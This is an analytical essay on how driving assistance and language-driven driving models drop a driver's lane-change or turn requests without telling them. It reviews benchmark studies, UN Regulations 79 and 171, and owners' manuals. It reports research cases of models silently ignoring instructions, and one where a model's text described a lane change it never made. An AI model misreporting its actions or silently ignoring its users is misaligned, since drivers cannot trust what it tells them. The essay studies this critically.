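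Even the better model therefore dropped about a third of lane changes on an empty road, although no check had rejected them. If the driver asked why the car had stayed in its lane, there would be no obstacle, such as a van, to give as the reason.

A car may do what the driver asked without following the instruction, because it might have made the same manoeuvre anyway. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same scene twice with opposite instructions, both feasible, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left would succeed once and fail once. In 93.2% of successful runs by the six main systems in the simulator tests, the system did not also succeed with the opposite instruction. The best systems completed both instructions in only about 1% of pairs.

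The criteria were strict. When they are relaxed, SimLingo does better, following both instructions in about 36% of pairs. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that passengers' instructions measurably changed the path a model planned on real-world data, and that the effect depended on how clearly they were worded. Instructions therefore have some influence, but it isn't dependable enough for a driver to assume that the car will act on them.

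In a case very close to the silent lane-change refusal on a motorway, You and colleagues asked NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 to keep its lane in one run and to move left in the other. It stayed in its lane both times and scored 100 out of 100 for driving in both runs. Across 30 such pairs of opposite instructions, covering speed, turns and lanes, the car's position differed by a median of 15 cm. A driver could not tell from the car's movement that it had received an instruction.

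Rephrasing a dropped request might help, but it might also make things worse. SimLingo turned left properly when told "Turn left at this intersection", but failed the safety criteria with two other wordings of the same request. You et al. ran each wording only once, so some of the difference could be chance. Even so, a driver who rephrases a dropped request can't assume that the car will treat it as the same instruction.

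### Declining without saying so

Xie and colleagues also tested instructions that were unsafe because of what was happening on the road, such as keeping lane and speed when an obstacle blocked the way. Over 150 routes, SimLingo had 166 collisions when set to prioritise instructions and 60 when set to prioritise safety, while SafeDriveVLA had 38. A model that ignored every instruction would do well on this test, so these results have to be read together with those from the empty-road test.

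SafeDriveVLA has something like a record of its refusals. Before it produces a path, it outputs one of three labels: "strict" for following the instruction at once, "cautious" for following it while giving way to hazards, and "fallback" for overriding it. Xie and colleagues use the label to shape the path, but software could also use it to tell the driver whether the car was waiting or had overridden the instruction, which would be better than silence. The label is not a reason code, because "fallback" is the same whether the cause is a lorry or a pedestrian. In a test on 600 images, the label was correct about 90% of the time, so some messages would be wrong.

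You et al. ran six cases in which the right response was to refuse or do something safer, such as when the car was told to park in an occupied space or cut in dangerously. Across the six main systems, only three runs fully succeeded, all of them refusals. None of the 24 attempts that called for a fallback or a safer alternative succeeded. The test interface gives the passenger no text, so a refusal here means only that the car safely did not do what it was asked, and a dropped request could get full marks.

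Adding text would not automatically solve this, because a model's words can differ from its driving. In one case, You et al. told Alpamayo 1.5 to keep its current lane. Its text output described a lane change, but the car correctly stayed in its lane. A driver who saw that text would have been worse informed than one who saw no message. This is another reason to base any message on the path the car is actually taking.

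Another approach puts an explicit check back in front of the model. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a driving agent that first estimates the probability that a spoken command explicitly asks it to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. It refuses the command if the probability is 0.8 or above, and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It ignores commands that are probably unrelated to driving and executes the rest.

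This gives the software a definite refusal it could report, but only when the wording of the command is the problem. "Change left" is a lawful request, so it would pass even with a van alongside. The agent would have to account for the van later, when it compares the likely consequences of its possible actions. The most common kind of refused request would therefore pass the check that is easiest to explain.

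### A rule that requires a reason

*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to refusals. In its simulated cities, a language model drives the car and handles requests from a simulated passenger. One of the model's optional guides covers unsafe requests, such as opening a door or playing a video while driving. Under this guide, the model must broadcast a refusal with a clear reason, explain the reason politely to the passenger and, where possible, offer an alternative, such as stopping before opening the door or playing music instead of a video.

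The scoring also penalises silence. A separate model judges each request, and doing nothing relevant earns zero. A refusal can count as resolving the request only if it is clear and truthful and there is evidence that the car lacks the requested capability. A promise does not count, nor does a command the car has yet to carry out. Silent inaction, which could pass as a refusal in *Language2Drive*, would fail here.

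Most of this is about equipment in the cabin, though. The guide's general wording covers anything that compromises safety, but its examples are doors, the boot and video. The judge's rule for accepting a refusal does not cover a lane change that the car can normally make but that is unsafe at that moment. It is also unclear how much the guide affects behaviour. Each of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested opened it in zero to nine of 112 tasks, but the models could have refused properly without it, and many tasks may have contained nothing to refuse.

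In VehicleArena, the language model that is driving gets the best reports about manoeuvres. If it selects a turn that is not available from its lane, the simulator rejects the turn, and the model has to change lanes and try again. If it gives two conflicting commands at once, the simulator follows the later one and returns the earlier one marked "superseded". The model gets one response if the car lacks the equipment for a command and another if the car has the equipment but the attempt to use it fails. When the simulator accepts a command, it warns that acceptance does not mean the car has completed the manoeuvre. All of these messages would be useful to a person who signals for a lane change in a Level 2 car.

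## What regulations require the car to report

When a system suppresses a lane change procedure, paragraph 6.2.8 of UN Regulation 171 requires it to "clearly inform the driver" with an optical signal, such as a symbol on the dashboard, together with a sound or a haptic signal, such as a vibration in the steering wheel. The sound or vibration matters because a driver waiting to change lanes is probably looking at a mirror.

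This would rule out all dropped lane changes if every refusal counted as suppression. But Regulation 171 uses the word "suppression" without defining it, and an older regulation is more specific.

### Seven grounds in Regulation 79

An earlier version of the duty appears in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment. Its Category C is for functions that change lanes when the driver switches on the indicator, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists where the two directions of traffic are physically separated.

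The lane change procedure starts with the indicator. The front tyre must reach the lane marking no sooner than three seconds and no later than five seconds after that. Until it does, the system must suppress the procedure in any of these situations:

- the lane change would make a vehicle behind brake too hard
- the driver overrides the system or switches it off
- the system reaches one of its limits, for example because it no longer detects the lane markings
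- the driver is not holding the steering wheel when the car is due to cross the marking
- the driver switches off the indicator
- five seconds pass and the car has not started to cross
- the sideways movement is not continuous

The system then has to show an optical warning and add a sound or a haptic signal. If the driver ended the procedure, the optical warning is enough.

The five-second limit is probably the most useful item for the driver because it applies whatever the cause. For example, after each start of the car, a Category C system must not change lanes until it has detected a moving object beyond its declared rearward range. A driver who joins an empty motorway may therefore signal and get no lane change. That cause is not on the list, but the driver should still get a warning after five seconds.

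The same applies when the car is going too slowly to change lanes. The rearward range must be at least 55 m, and a car with only that range may not normally change lanes below about 85 km/h. A driver stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h in such a car would at least learn that it will not change lanes.

Regulation 79 also requires the system to report a sensor blocked by dirt, ice or snow, no later than when the driver switches on the indicator. Such a report would have helped the Tesla owner who spent a day signalling and could not rule out a dirty camera.

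This wording dates from 2018, and UNECE has since amended it. In 2020 CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and carmakers, proposed clearer grounds for suppression. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles had been divided on such amendments for several sessions before it adopted a later version, according to *UN R79* (2020) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### A longer wait under Regulation 171

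Regulation 171 keeps the warning but drops the list of grounds and the fixed limit of five seconds.

| | Regulation 79, Category C (2018) | Regulation 171, original version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest start of the lane change | 5 seconds after the driver signals | 7 seconds, or longer where national traffic rules allow |
| Grounds for suppression | Seven | None listed |
| Signal if the system suppresses the procedure | Optical, plus sound or haptic | Optical, plus sound or haptic |
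| Signal if the driver cancels | Optical | None specified |
| Meaning of "stand-by" | Ready to change lanes | Not steering or controlling speed, whether ready or not |

There is a good case for the longer wait, because in slow traffic a gap often opens after about ten seconds, and a strict limit would force the driver to signal repeatedly. But the longer wait also delays when the system has to report failure, and the carmaker can largely decide when that is.

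Suppose a driver at 100 km/h signals 600 m before an exit that is one lane away, and a line of cars fills that lane. Under Regulation 79, the driver gets the warning after five seconds, about 460 m before the exit, and can still change lanes by hand. Under Regulation 171, the system might keep indicating for 15 seconds before cancelling the lane change, when the car would be about 180 m from the exit. By the rough takeover timings used earlier, the driver needed to know by 250 m before the exit.

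The reporting duty in Regulation 171 may be wider than the one in Regulation 79 and cover an abort as well. The grounds in Regulation 79 apply only until the tyre reaches the marking, but Regulation 171 has no such cut-off, and its definition of the procedure includes the crossing itself.

Cars under either set of rules can be on the road at the same time. Regulation 171 does not apply to a lane-change function approved under Regulation 79, unless the carmaker declares the function to be part of its DCAS.

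### Signalling while the feature is in stand-by

A driver can also signal while the lane-change feature cannot respond. Under Regulation 171, a feature that is on but not steering or controlling speed is in stand-by. It is then either "passive", meaning ready to work, or "inactive", meaning that it is outside its limits or some precondition prevents it from working.

A driver may switch on the indicator while the feature is inactive because the lane markings have worn away. UNECE defines the lane change procedure as a sequence of operations "aimed at performing a lane change", beginning with the indicator lamps. Read literally, this means the procedure has begun, and if the car then stays in its lane, the system has suppressed the procedure and must signal this.

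A carmaker could reply that an inactive feature never began a procedure, so it had nothing to suppress. Regulation 79 gives this reply some support, because it allows the procedure to begin only if the lane-keeping function is already active. The text of Regulation 171 does not settle the question.

If the carmaker is right, the driver has to rely on more general requirements. Paragraph 5.3.5.1 requires the system to notify the driver immediately when it identifies that a feature has exceeded one of its limits. This notice could come ten minutes before the driver signals, and the paragraph does not require the system to repeat it. A driver who missed or forgot the notice would then get no response to the indicator.

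Paragraph 5.5.4.1.1 requires the system to inform the driver of its status, but it lists only "stand-by" and "active". Showing the same stand-by symbol whether the feature is ready or unable to work would seem to meet that requirement. UNECE also requires messages to be unambiguous, so an approval authority could object, but the regulation does not explicitly require separate symbols for the two cases.

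These duties do not cover a feature that is off, as in the case of the Tesla owner whose new driver profile had disabled automatic lane changes. Regulation 171 also requires the whole system to be off after each new start, whatever the driver had selected before. A driver who forgets to switch it back on would soon notice having to steer by hand, but could more easily miss that lane changing is off while lane keeping is on.

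### Confirmed lane changes and turns

Paragraph 5.3.7.2.3.5 can forbid the system to start a lane change that the car proposed, even after the driver agrees to it. Besides the conditions given earlier, the system must normally predict that it will finish the lane change before the car comes to a standstill, and it must not have assessed the target lane as outside its limits. The paragraph does not require a message if the system does not start the lane change.

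Whether paragraph 6.2.8 fills this gap may depend on which control the driver used. A driver who confirms with the indicator has switched on the lamps, so on a literal reading the procedure has begun and the system must report suppressing it. If the driver pulls a separate stalk, as in the older Tesla Model S, and the system drops the lane change before switching on the lamps, then on the same reading the procedure has not begun and the paragraph does not require a report.

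The general duties probably don't require the car to report a manoeuvre dropped because of traffic. They cover the system's limits and failures, and a van in the next lane is neither, because the feature is meant to handle traffic. The system must still inform the driver of a confirmed manoeuvre it intends to carry out, so the proposal should disappear from the display when the system drops the manoeuvre. But a driver who has just agreed and looked up at the mirror could easily miss that.

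Paragraph 6.2.8 is in the part of the regulation on lane changes, and the part on turns, roundabouts and obstacles has no equivalent. A system that drops a requested turn, as the Model Y seems to have done, would therefore break no specific reporting rule. The regulation does require a visual warning if something unexpectedly forces the car to stop during a planned manoeuvre, but a car that misses a turn usually keeps driving.

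Some turns need a lane change first. Under paragraph 6.2.8, the driver should get a signal if the car starts indicating and then cannot reach the turning lane. The paragraph no longer applies if the car reaches that lane and then drives straight across the junction, even though this failure seems more alarming.

### Routes

The duty to report does not cover a route as a whole, because a route is a series of separate manoeuvres and has no "procedure" for the system to suppress. If the car indicates for the lane change that leads to an exit and then abandons the lane change, it has to report that. But if dense traffic keeps the planner from ever switching on the indicator, the car can drive past the exit without any specific duty to report it.

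An exit that the system can never take is arguably one of the system's limits, and paragraph 5.5.4.1.1 requires the system to inform the driver of a limit it detects ahead. A driver could therefore have a stronger claim to a warning about a permanent limitation, which they can read about in the manual, than about a traffic problem that arose a few seconds ago.

### No duty to give a reason

In the original version of Regulation 171, none of these paragraphs requires the car to explain why it refused a lane change. The car could give the same symbol and chime whether the cause was a van alongside, a solid line or a sensor with too short a range.

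The regulation comes closest to requiring the system to give a reason when a failure has made a feature unavailable. If the driver tries to switch that feature on, the system must report both the failure and that the feature is unavailable. It must also tell the driver when they need to take a specific action, which might cover a message to hold the steering wheel.

Carmakers must publish free information about the system's limits and the meaning of its messages, in language that non-specialists can understand. A driver can use it after a journey to look up a symbol or learn why lane changes fail in general, but not to find out why a particular lane change failed.

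A sound without a reason can also mislead the driver. The system must not start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention to the road. If the driver looks at the central screen for too long and signals for a lane change just as that warning starts, they hear a chime but may not know whether it is about where they were looking or the lane change. The regulation requires the system to rank simultaneous messages by urgency, so the attention warning could well come first.

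The authorities that approve cars may not find out how often requests fail. Carmakers must report to them at least once a year on how many times the system deactivated itself or one of its features, broken down into failures, exceeded limits and other causes. The reports need not include suppressed lane changes. Adding these would be fairly easy, and the figures would show which models suppress lane changes most often and why.

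### The objection to prominent notices

The argument that more messages are not always better has come up in amendments to Regulation 79. Drivers who used one control to switch on both lane keeping and lane changing on an ordinary road, where Category C lane changes are not allowed, had to operate it again when they reached a motorway. The case for one proposed amendment was that this was confusing and discouraged people from using the function. Under the proposal, lane changing would go into stand-by automatically, with a clear notice to the driver.

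The drafters did not want a "prominent" notice as the car entered the motorway. According to the justification on GlobalAutoRegs, the driver "may be distracted or annoyed" by it when they need to concentrate fully on the road. The drafters suggested waiting until the car was in a regular lane. They gave examples of suitable notices, such as a pop-up or a blinking symbol, without prescribing one.

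UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the amendment in June 2023 by 32 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 9 to the 03 series of amendments* (2023). The notice is therefore still required, but its form is less restricted.

The objection is reasonable for a driver who is merging and has not requested anything from the car. It is weaker against a refusal message, because the driver has just signalled and is already waiting to see what the car will do. Silence may take up more of their attention than a short message would, since they have to keep checking whether the car has started the manoeuvre, but repeated messages are harder to justify.

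### Later versions and system-initiated lane changes

UNECE has adopted two series of amendments to Regulation 171 since the original version. On 26 September 2025, the 01 series became binding on the countries that apply the regulation, according to a United Nations notification (2025). It allows the system to start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation and lets some systems omit the request to keep hands on the wheel, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2024).

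*Who Is in Control?*, a post on the European Commission's discussion forum Futurium, describes the new warning for lane changes the driver did not request. The system must give at least three seconds of continuous visual and audible or haptic notice before the car moves sideways, and the driver must be able to reject the manoeuvre. If the post is accurate, drivers have a firmer right to be told about a lane change they did not request than about a requested turn that the car drops.

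The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, opposed these changes while UNECE was still discussing them. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) argued that Level 2 cars should have neither function until scientists agree that they are safe. His main objection is that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods, and that a driver who is watching the road may still be thinking about something else. He also thinks it unfair to hold drivers responsible for a manoeuvre they did not make.

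Mütze also describes the paradox of a system that nearly always works and so encourages drivers to rely on it too much. Drivers may stay alert if the system fails often enough to need their help, but nobody would accept a rule that required it to fail. Better refusal messages would not answer this objection, because a driver who has stopped paying attention could miss them too. They would help an attentive driver who has misunderstood what the car is doing, which is the more usual situation for someone who has just used the indicator.

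UNECE adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but thought that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

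The earlier versions are also still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to amend paragraph 5.3.5.1 of the original text, including the rules on how a feature changes mode when it reaches a limit. The proposal was due for a vote in November 2026. A driver who signals while the feature is in stand-by may have to rely on this paragraph, so even a small change in wording could matter.

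Carmakers are starting to sell systems that perform the manoeuvres with the weakest reporting duties in the original text. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*, reports that Germany's vehicle authority has approved MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO under Regulation 171. The system follows a whole navigation route, including turns at junctions and motorway exits. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can try it from December 2026.

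EU countries may also vote soon on Tesla's FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date. In April, ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee that meets behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU based on one country's approval.

### The United States, China and ISO

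The UN rules do not apply in the United States or Canada, as Mütze points out. A carmaker may well use the same warning everywhere, but paragraph 6.2.8 gives American drivers no right to it. The Tesla owner in Phoenix whose car would not enter the high-occupancy lane therefore could not have relied on this rule.

China is writing its own standard and watching Regulation 171 closely. In January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative asked UNECE why the regulation changed so often and whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. In May, China also objected that a proposed category of "highway-like" roads did not fit its road classification, so the two sets of rules may differ on where a car can offer these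 functions.

Regulation 171 lets each carmaker choose the symbol and sound for a suppressed lane change, so a driver who has learned what a double chime means in one car may hear something different in the next. The regulation's introduction calls for a uniform standard, perhaps from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for the messages, signals and operating modes of Level 2 systems, so that drivers can move safely between makes.

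## What production cars tell the driver

Owner's manuals and support pages are the main public record of what a car displays after its driver signals for a lane change. General Motors (GM) publishes the most detail, for its hands-free system Super Cruise, so a lane-change request in Super Cruise is a useful baseline for comparing other systems.

### A request in Super Cruise

Buick, a GM brand, explains in *How to use Super Cruise* that the driver checks that the next lane is clear, then moves the indicator lever without needing to latch it. The instrument display shows a message that Super Cruise is looking for an opening, then "Auto Lane Change: Changing Lanes" when the car starts to move over, and finally a message confirming that the car has finished. GMC's *How to Use Super Cruise*, which covers 2027 models, also describes a picture of the road in which a grey line appears in the target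 lane during the search and turns green when the lane change is in progress.

The "looking for an opening" message is useful because a flashing indicator alone doesn't show that the system has accepted the request. With the message, the driver knows it makes sense to wait.

If the car finds no gap "in a certain amount of time", the display shows a "canceled" message and the car stays in its lane. Neither Buick nor GMC publishes the time limit, which matters to a driver approaching an exit because a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 m in every five seconds of searching.

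Buick and GMC describe the "canceled" message only as text, and the driver may well be looking in the mirror when it appears. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, written for service technicians, describes a more helpful notice on 2021 and 2022 models. If the lane is unavailable, the car tells the driver to complete the merge by hand.

When Super Cruise refuses to change lanes because its blind-spot system detects a vehicle, warning icons light up in the outside mirrors. This is probably the best-placed sign of refusal in any of these cars, because it appears where the driver is looking and shows the cause. But the icons also light up for passing traffic in ordinary driving, so the driver has to work out that the detected vehicle is why the car has not changed lanes.

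The alert is much stronger once the car has begun to leave its lane. If the system then can't detect the lane lines, or detects another vehicle entering the target lane or an inattentive driver, it cancels the lane change. The Super Cruise symbol turns red and the driver has to take the wheel immediately. According to GM TechLink, a light bar on the steering wheel also flashes red, and a chime may sound or the seat may vibrate, depending on the car's settings.

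GM therefore documents a sound or vibration for the dangerous failure and only text for the harmless one. This is sensible, since drivers might stop taking a vibrating seat seriously if they felt it after every missed gap, but it makes the harmless failure easy to miss.

If Super Cruise is unavailable or disengages, the driver can also read the reason by pressing the Super Cruise button within ten seconds. OnStar's *Super Cruise* gives "No Road Information", "Driving in Exit Lane" and "Looking Away from Road for Too Long" as examples. GMC's newer instructions are to press and hold the button right away.

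This is close to a reason code that the driver can call up, but GM does not say it covers a cancelled lane change. Super Cruise stays on after the "canceled" message, so pressing its button then would switch it off. A driver who pressed it to find out why the car had stayed in its lane could end up steering by hand, still without an explanation.

### Signs before the driver signals

A car can also show whether a lane change is possible before the driver requests one. Polestar's *Changing lanes with Pilot Assist*, from the 2025 manual for the Polestar 2, describes an arrow that points in the direction of a possible lane change. Pilot Assist, the company's steering and speed assistant, can help with lane changes at 60 to 150 km/h if traffic allows.

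The arrow helps only a driver who looks at the instrument panel first, and it could disappear while they check the mirror. Polestar describes the messages for a lane change that becomes unavailable after it has started, but not what happens if the driver signals when there is no arrow. The car shows lane changes as animations if the driver has set the panel to "surround" mode, and as symbols and messages in "calm" and "map" modes.

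Kia uses the colour of a small indicator to show the status of Highway Lane Change Assist. According to Kia's *Display and control*, from a 2026 American manual, the indicator is green when the function is ready and grey when it is on standby. It blinks green while the function is operating and blinks white briefly after a cancellation. Kia's sister company, Hyundai, has a function of the same name. According to Hyundai's *HDA Basic Function Operation*, the lane lines on the display also turn white when a lane change is not possible.

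Unlike GM, Tesla and Polestar, Kia also documents a message that appears if the driver uses the indicator lever when the function cannot operate. Kia does not give the message's wording or say whether it includes an explanation.

An explanation would be useful because the grey indicator has many possible causes. Kia's *Highway Lane Change Assist standby* lists sharp curves, narrow lanes, a nearby toll gate and a road that ends ahead without a junction. The function also stays on standby until the car has detected a vehicle behind it more than once since the driver switched the car on. This condition looks much like the requirement in UN Regulation 79 that the car first detect a moving object behind it, yet Kia's *Turning ON Highway Lane Change Assist* includes the condition for American cars, which the UN rules do not cover.

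At 20 to 40 mph (30 to 60 km/h), an American Kia must also detect vehicles in the lanes on both sides before its lane-change function is ready. If those lanes are empty, the function goes on standby. This condition is harder to guess, because most drivers would expect empty lanes to make a lane change easier.

The speed range varies by market. Kia's *Highway Lane Change Assist available*, from a 2026 British manual, gives 30 to 60 km/h for Australia and 30 to 80 km/h for Europe. At 70 km/h with no other traffic, the function could be ready in an Australian car but would be on standby in a European one. The European limit probably comes from a Regulation 79 rule that stops cars with short-range rear sensors from changing lanes at lower speeds.

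The function becomes ready above 20 mph and returns to standby only below 15 mph, so at 18 mph a car that has been slowing down may still show green, while one that is speeding up shows grey.

### Waiting for a gap

Tesla's display is better at showing why the car is waiting. According to *Autosteer*, from Tesla's Model S manual, the car changes lanes when the driver signals with Autosteer on, provided the markings permit it, the cameras have a clear view, and there is no vehicle in the blind spot or obstacle in the near half of the target lane. If something is in the way, the instrument display shows it in red, and the car does not complete the lane change until it is safe.

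Tesla's display shows the vehicle blocking a lane change in red, so the driver can see at a glance why the car is waiting. But Tesla gives no time limit for the wait and describes no message to mark its end, so the driver may not know whether the request is still active. Super Cruise clearly shows the driver when a request has ended, but often doesn't give the cause.

An earlier version of the Tesla feature did time out. TeslaTap's *Increase Lane Change Timeout after Initiation*, a feature request on an owners' site, complains that the car abandoned the lane change after a few seconds, often in only moderate traffic. Sometimes it started to move over and then swung back, which the request calls "very dangerous" because the driver behind had seen the signal. The site now marks the request as implemented.

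Tesla's other conditions are harder for the driver to see. The minimum speed for a lane change depends on the region, the speed of traffic in the next lane and "other factors", so the driver can't look it up. A blocked camera produces a message. If the car has too little data for a lane change, the display shows "a series of warnings", but Tesla does not give their wording. Tesla describes no warning for markings that forbid a lane change. This all applies to Autosteer, and a driver using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) may see something different.

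Openpilot is free driver-assistance software that owners can add to many ordinary cars. According to the developers' blog post *A drive to Taco Bell*, it blocks a lane change if the car's factory-fitted blind-spot monitor detects a vehicle. When the post appeared, openpilot relied on these monitors alone to judge whether a lane change was safe. In a car without them, the software presumably had no basis for blocking a lane change into an occupied lane, so only the driver could check.

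### Lane changes that fail halfway

A Tesla must detect the far marking of the target lane midway through a lane change. If it can't, it aborts the change and steers back to its original lane. According to an older Model 3 manual, the car responded more drastically, cancelling both the lane change and Autosteer and displaying an instruction on the touchscreen to take the wheel immediately.

The newer behaviour is easier on the driver because the car keeps steering. But it may be easier to misread, since Tesla does not describe a specific message for it. When the car drifts over and comes back, the driver might reasonably think it has avoided another vehicle.

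When a Kia cancels a lane change, the driver urgently needs to know whether the car is still steering. Kia's *Canceling Highway Lane Change Assist* warns American drivers that the car may steer back towards the centre of its lane or that steering assistance may stop, depending on driving conditions. The British manual warns that steering assistance will stop temporarily. A message appears whether the car steers back or stops assisting, but Kia does not specify whether the message tells the driver which has happened. Polestar advises the driver to "take full control of the vehicle as required" after an interrupted lane change.

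### One lever, several meanings

In some of these cars, whether a lane change happens depends as much on how the driver moves the turn-signal lever as on the traffic. A Ford service bulletin says simply that in version 1.4 of BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, the driver signals and the car changes lanes when the path is clear.

In *BlueCruise Lane Change "Canceled by Driver"*, a thread on a Mustang Mach-E forum, Jeff-NoVA complained that a light push on the lever led to an orange "canceled by driver" message at least half the time. Jeff-NoVA had been careful not to bump the steering wheel, and latching the lever fully always worked. A second owner had the same experience and suspected that the car checks traffic for a moment before it moves, so a quick tap may end too soon. Three others found that a tap worked well. These few posts can't show how common the problem is.

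If the second owner is right, the message is accurate in a narrow sense, because the software may treat the lever's return to the centre as a cancellation. Hyundai describes similar behaviour in its cars, where a slight push keeps the request open after the driver lets go, but moving a fully pushed lever back to the centre before the car reaches the lane line cancels it. The orange message gives a reason that the driver can't use, because a driver who doesn't believe they cancelled anything is likely to look for the wrong mistake.

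The lever in a Tesla can also make the car accelerate towards the vehicle ahead, which Tesla calls Overtake Acceleration. A brief signal triggers it if the car is doing more than 45 mph (72 km/h), is below its set speed and has a vehicle ahead and a clear lane beside it. With Autosteer on, the driver has to engage the signal fully to change lanes. Overtake Acceleration probably still worked for the owner whose driver profile had lane changes switched off, which would explain the surge the owner felt. The same signal can also slow the car if it is in the outermost lane within 50 m of a motorway exit, because Autosteer treats the signal as an intention to leave.

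In sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, the driver starts a lane change by signalling and then nudging the steering wheel in the same direction, according to the default setting described in sunnypilot's *Auto Lane Change*. A driver used to another system could signal and wait indefinitely, even though the system is working normally. The nudge is useful, though, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel if they need to change lanes themselves. Owners can turn off the nudge requirement, and can also have the car wait until the blind spot is clear.

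Sometimes the driver does not know whether the car has the feature. Another owner in the Mach-E thread took a 2022 car to a dealership twice for a BlueCruise update and got a different explanation each time. One was that lane changes worked only on 2023 and later models. Jeff-NoVA's car was also a 2022 model. Ford now advises owners to check the driver-assistance settings, which list the lane-change features installed on that car. This is a good first step when a signal gets no response.

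### What the manuals document

The table compares lane changes that the driver requests. "Not documented" means the maker's instructions do not cover the point. The BlueCruise entries on refusals come from owners' posts, and "unclear" marks points the posts do not settle.

| System | Main conditions | Sign that the system has the request | Sign of refusal | Noticeable without looking at the instrument display? | Reason given? |
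|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | Compatible road, attentive driver, visible lane lines, a gap, no trailer | "Looking for an opening" message; grey line on newer models | "Canceled" message; red symbol if it fails halfway | Mirror icons for a vehicle in the blind spot; chime or seat vibration if it fails halfway | Mirror icons point to a vehicle; otherwise not documented for a lane change |
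| Tesla Auto Lane Change | Autosteer on, markings that permit it, clear cameras, free lane | Not documented before the car moves | Obstacle in red while the car waits; warnings if data are inadequate | Not documented | Obstacle in red; otherwise not documented |
| Polestar Pilot Assist | 60–150 km/h, steering assistance on, suitable traffic | Animation, or symbols and messages | Not documented at the start; message if interrupted | Not documented | Not documented |
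| Kia Highway Lane Change Assist | Hands on wheel, broken line, vehicle detected behind since start, no collision risk | Indicator blinks green | Message; indicator blinks white after a cancellation | Not documented | Not documented |
| Ford BlueCruise | Clear path | Unclear | Orange "canceled by driver" message | Unclear | Blames the driver, perhaps misleadingly |
| sunnypilot | Signal plus a nudge of the wheel by default, clear lane markings | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

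A manual may leave out a warning that the car gives. The 2025 British edition of Kia's *Display and control* describes messages for when a requested lane change cannot start and when the system cancels it, but no sound or vibration. Yet the UN rules require a sound or vibration when a system suppresses a lane change, so a British Kia may well give one even though this part of the manual does not mention it. Kia's *Highway Driving Assist malfunction* mentions warning sounds that a driver might not hear in noisy surroundings, but does not link them to lane changes.

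Reasons are easier to find for actions the car takes than for those it refuses. The car-review site Edmunds reports that when BlueCruise 1.5 starts a lane change by itself, it gives a video and audio prompt and displays the reason, such as slower traffic ahead. Another Ford bulletin describes a symbol that shows why the car is slowing down before a curve. Since Ford's display can already show short explanations while the car is moving, it could also show why a lane change was refused.

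## How silence changes the driver's picture of the situation

A planner that rejects a lane change because of a fast car behind has detected a hazard the driver needs to know about. If no message follows, the driver may give up waiting, take the wheel and steer into the lane the planner rejected as unsafe.

### Seven seconds on a motorway

Suppose a car is following a van at 100 km/h, and the car's driver wants to overtake. The driver looks in the mirror, sees another car 65 m back in the next lane, and signals. The other car is doing 130 km/h, so it gains 8.3 m every second. The driver's own car normally reaches the lane line three to five seconds after the signal, and it shows no message if its planner rejects the lane change.

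| Time since the signal | Gap to the fast car | Planner | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 65 m | Predicts a gap of 40 m when the car could first cross the line, but needs 43 m | Thinks there is room and expects the car to move over soon |
| 3 s | 40 m | Refuses and stays in the lane | Expects the car to move at any moment |
| 5 s | 23 m | Stays in the lane | Realises that the car is not going to move |
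| 6 s | 15 m | Gives way to the driver's steering | Starts to steer into the next lane |
| 7 s | 7 m | No longer steering | Is close to the lane line |

If the driver of the fast car sees the drift begin at six seconds and brakes one second later, they have 7 m to slow by 30 km/h. That takes braking of about 5 m/s², well over the 3 m/s² that UN Regulation 171 allows an automated lane change to cause. If the driver changing lanes had waited until about nine seconds, the fast car would have passed and the lane would have been empty.

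The driver would avoid this by checking the mirror again before steering, but the wait makes that check easier to forget. Someone who changes lanes by hand looks, signals and steers in one sequence. Here the driver looked when they expected the car to change lanes, then steered six seconds later.

The driver is wrong at all three levels of situation awareness. At the perception level, they last saw the fast car six seconds ago, and it is now 50 m closer. At the comprehension level, they do not know why their own car stayed in its lane. If they decide that they didn't push the lever far enough, or that the feature is switched off, they will still think the next lane is clear, because neither explanation involves traffic. At the projection level, they spend five seconds expecting their own car to change lanes, and then expect the gap they saw at the start to be there when they steer.

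The planner could have corrected each of these errors. Its collision check had detected the fast car, compared its distance with the required gap and predicted where it would be three seconds later. Even a brief warning about the car behind, given at three seconds, would have reached the driver while that car was still 40 m away.

It is reasonable for an attentive driver to wait the full five seconds. Suppose the car carries out nine requests in ten, and is equally likely to reach the line at any moment between three and five seconds. For the first three seconds, the driver can learn nothing from the lack of movement, so the chance that the planner has refused is still 10%. After four seconds, half of the successful lane changes would have reached the line, and the chance of a refusal is

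0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

After four and a half seconds, the chance that the car won't make the manoeuvre is 31%, and after five it is 100%. In about half a second, the driver goes from thinking that the car will probably still move to knowing that it won't, and by then the gap has shrunk to 23 m. Tesla's Autosteer has no published time limit, so its driver has no clear point at which to rule out the manoeuvre.

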